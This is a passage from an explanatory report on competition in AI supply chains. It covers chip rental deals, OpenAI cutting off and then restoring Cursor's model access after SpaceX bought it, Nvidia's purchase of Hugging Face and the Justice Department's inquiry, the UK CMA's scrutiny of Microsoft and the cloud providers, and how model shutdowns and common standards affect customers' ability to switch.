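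Many developers rent their chips, sometimes from a company that also makes models. Reflection AI, which develops open models, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for access to Nvidia chips from July 2026 through 2029. SpaceX also owns xAI, the developer of Grok. According to OODA Loop, either company can end the contract with 90 days' notice after the first three months. SpaceX has a strong reason to continue, because it would lose $1.8 billion a year by ending the contract. But if SpaceX did end it, Reflection would have 90 days to find a large number of chips elsewhere.

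Korinek and Vipra worry that a company that controls an essential input and also makes models could withhold the input from competitors or sell it to them on worse terms. They also point out that such combinations can lower prices. Suppose a chip maker and a cloud company each add 50% to their costs, and the cloud company has no expenses besides the chip. A chip that costs $10,000 to make then costs the customer $22,500. A merged company that added 50% once would charge $15,000.

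An inquiry into the cloud business by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) recommended considering Microsoft and Amazon for "strategic market status", which would let the CMA impose rules on them. In March 2026, the CMA instead began working with both companies on voluntary changes, according to Macfarlanes' *Windows Of Opportunity* (2026). By October, the companies had connected their data centres with competitors', starting with Google's, and had dropped the fees for moving data out when a customer switches. The CMA still saw barriers to switching and to using several clouds at once, according to The Indian Express's *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft's business software grip*, and it has kept the option of a formal investigation.

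These changes make it easier for a company to move its work from one large cloud to another, but they do much less to help a new cloud company that cannot get enough chips.

### OpenAI and Cursor

A laboratory can also compete with the companies that buy its models. Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers choose among models from several laboratories. In June 2026, SpaceX agreed to buy it for $60 billion, to compete with the coding agents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. Fortune (2026) also reported that SpaceX and Cursor were training a model together. When the sale closed in August, OpenAI was supplying models to Cursor, which now belonged to a competitor, while selling its own coding agent, Codex.

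On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November (*Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, 2026). Their contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners, and OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed. Cursor would get no new models in the meantime.

OpenAI's stated reason was that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Twitter and xAI now both belong to SpaceX. OpenAI added that it had a new level of responsibility for how customers used its next model, Astra.

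Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, answered by reminding users that Cursor had been one of OpenAI's earliest customers and had worked closely with it for years. Pipeline Mag quotes him in *OpenAI Cutting Off Cursor Shows Who Really Owns Your Coding Tool* (2026), an article it labels as AI-generated. The article also reports that programmers could keep using OpenAI's models in Cursor's chat by paying OpenAI directly, but not in autocomplete, which runs on Cursor's own models.

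An analyst at the research firm IDC argued in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the decision strengthened Codex and made access to models a weapon in the competition between coding tools. OpenAI did not give competitive advantage as a reason, but a laboratory could easily have that motive as well as its stated one.

A laboratory profits from refusing to supply a customer only if enough of that customer's users move to the laboratory's own product. Suppose a coding tool's users bring a laboratory $40 million a year in profit, but would bring $160 million if they all moved to the laboratory's own tool. The laboratory gains by cutting off the coding tool only if more than a quarter of the users move. In a tool like Cursor, many users might stay and switch to another model, such as Claude. A supplier therefore has less to gain from a refusal when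 its customers already offer several good models.

On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access to its models without setting a new end date. On 2 December, it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had renamed Cursor as Grok Build two days earlier. Programmers would keep access to OpenAI's models in the tool and also get the GPT-6 family, including Astra. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs, but neither company disclosed the financial terms.

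Protecting outputs may matter because SpaceX trains its own models and could learn from OpenAI's answers. The companies have said too little for outsiders to tell whether the new terms solved OpenAI's problem. TechCrunch suggested other motives, which Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats as guesses. OpenAI may have wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public, and SpaceX may have wanted OpenAI as a customer for its data centres.

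Anthropic had made a similar decision in June 2025. After reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, another coding tool, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for the company to sell Claude to OpenAI. OpenAI's purchase later fell through. Cursor had eleven weeks' notice and eventually kept its supplier, but in both cases a planned or completed change of owner put the supply at risk.

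### Nvidia and Hugging Face

In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia says more than 18 million people use the repository, according to AiSeek's *DOJ probes Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face acquisition* (2026), a summary of CNBC's reporting. Nvidia promised that Hugging Face would continue to support a range of chip, cloud and AI providers, and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

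Reuters reported on 28 October that the US Justice Department was asking how the purchase would affect competition. According to two unnamed sources, officials asked whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", how it might use the site to harm rivals or gain leverage over them, and who Hugging Face's competitors were. EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026) notes that CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry, but not these particular questions.

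The Justice Department routinely questions companies about proposed mergers, and many inquiries never lead to a lawsuit. An inquiry therefore does not establish that Nvidia did anything wrong or that the purchase would reduce competition. The department has also spent years examining Nvidia's wider conduct, including whether the company offered customers more AI chips if they also bought its networking equipment.

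Nvidia has good reasons to keep Hugging Face open. Each popular open-weight model creates demand for chips, and Nvidia sells more of them than anyone else. If it restricted the site, developers could publish elsewhere, and Nvidia would have damaged a business that had just cost it almost $13 billion.

Nvidia could still favour its own products without restricting anyone's access to models. The site could recommend Nvidia's chips for running a model, or send more requests to inference providers that use them. The site's software could support Nvidia's new chips months before it supported AMD's. Nvidia might also see early which models were becoming popular and which chips people ran them on. All of this could make it harder for other chip makers to compete, and they are already in the weakest position.

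Nvidia's purchase of SchedMD in December 2025 was smaller but raised similar worries. SchedMD's open-source software helps to run supercomputers, and some AI specialists feared losing access to it. Nvidia promised to keep the software open. The Justice Department has examined this purchase too.

Nvidia is also discussing a takeover of Reflection AI or a larger investment in it, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that open models run on, could then own both a developer of these models and the main site for distributing them.

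The purchase became less certain in November, when Jensen Huang, a prominent supporter of open-weight models, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. Hugging Face's head, Clément Delangue, promised to keep fighting for open-source AI but gave no news of the sale, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*. Huang was chief executive again by 1 December, when he answered questions from members of Congress. The subpoenas that Nvidia received around that time concern the smuggling of chips to China and have no known connection with Hugging Face. The Standard's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026) reports that prosecutors treat Nvidia as a witness.

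### An assistant inside the office software

Most office workers never visit a model repository. They are more likely to use the AI assistant in software they already have, so that software is also a distribution channel for models. On 16 October 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software. About 20 million people in Britain use Microsoft's products each month, including Word, Excel and, increasingly, the AI assistant Copilot.

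The CMA provisionally found that customers faced barriers to switching and that other developers could not easily overcome the advantages of Microsoft's integrated products. It plans to examine whether rival assistants can compete with Copilot on equal terms. It was not persuaded that AI would erode Microsoft's power within five years, according to The Legal 500's *The CMA Turns To Enterprise Software* (2026).

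Microsoft disagrees with the CMA and says its products, including Copilot, work with competing services. The final decision is due by 13 February 2027. Giving Microsoft the status would not mean that it had broken the law.

If the CMA is right, a developer could build a better assistant than Copilot and still reach few of these workers. A marketplace would help the developer only if employers were willing to look there and could connect the assistant to their documents and email.

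### What keeps control from becoming narrower

New models overtake old ones quickly, as the changing leaders on OpenRouter showed. This limits the power of any one laboratory, because customers can threaten to leave, but it does little to limit that of chip makers and cloud companies, which can supply whichever laboratory is ahead. Some of them also invest in several laboratories. For example, Korinek and Vipra list Nvidia as an investor in OpenAI, Inflection AI and Mistral, and Amazon as an investor in Anthropic and Perplexity.

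Competition among inference providers keeps open-weight models cheap and prevents any single provider from blocking a customer's access to these models. But the providers all need chips, and many may rent them from the same cloud companies. They also can't supply a closed model that its developer refuses to sell.

A developer can't take back weights that people have already downloaded. If a company with a copy has suitable computers and the licence allows it, the company can keep running the model even after the repository changes hands or the developer goes out of business. But the copy doesn't improve, and the developer can keep its next model closed.

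Customers of closed models have no such protection, even when they are on good terms with the laboratory. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 in its API on 11 December 2026. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), customers' fine-tuned versions stop working on the same day. A million of the online shop's replies would cost $1,500 with GPT-5 mini and $4,500 with OpenAI's recommended replacement. Another new model, GPT-6 Luna, would cost $450 and might work well, but the shop would have to test the replies again to find out.

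Common standards make such changes easier. Without a common standard, connecting five laboratories' models to 20 tools could take 100 connections. If every model and tool supports Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, 25 are enough, one for each model and each tool. Korinek and Vipra recommend common API standards for the same reason. They also suggest that aggregators could let people try several models with one subscription.

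Standards work best between the model and the software around it. They don't transfer a fine-tuned model's training to another model, and even OpenAI's own replacements for GPT-5 accept different settings for how long the model should reason. A standard also can't force a laboratory to supply a customer. Cursor already let its users switch models with a click, but that didn't help those who wanted the model OpenAI planned to withdraw.

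Governments could require laboratories to supply all customers on equal terms, as they often require of electricity companies. Korinek and Vipra discuss such rules, which could also stop a laboratory from favouring its own products. A strict rule might have prevented OpenAI from refusing Cursor because of who owned it. But it would also make it harder for a laboratory to turn away a customer it believed would misuse a dangerous model. Korinek and Vipra expect this conflict to grow as models become more capable, and think governments may eventually have to accept less competition for the sake of safety.
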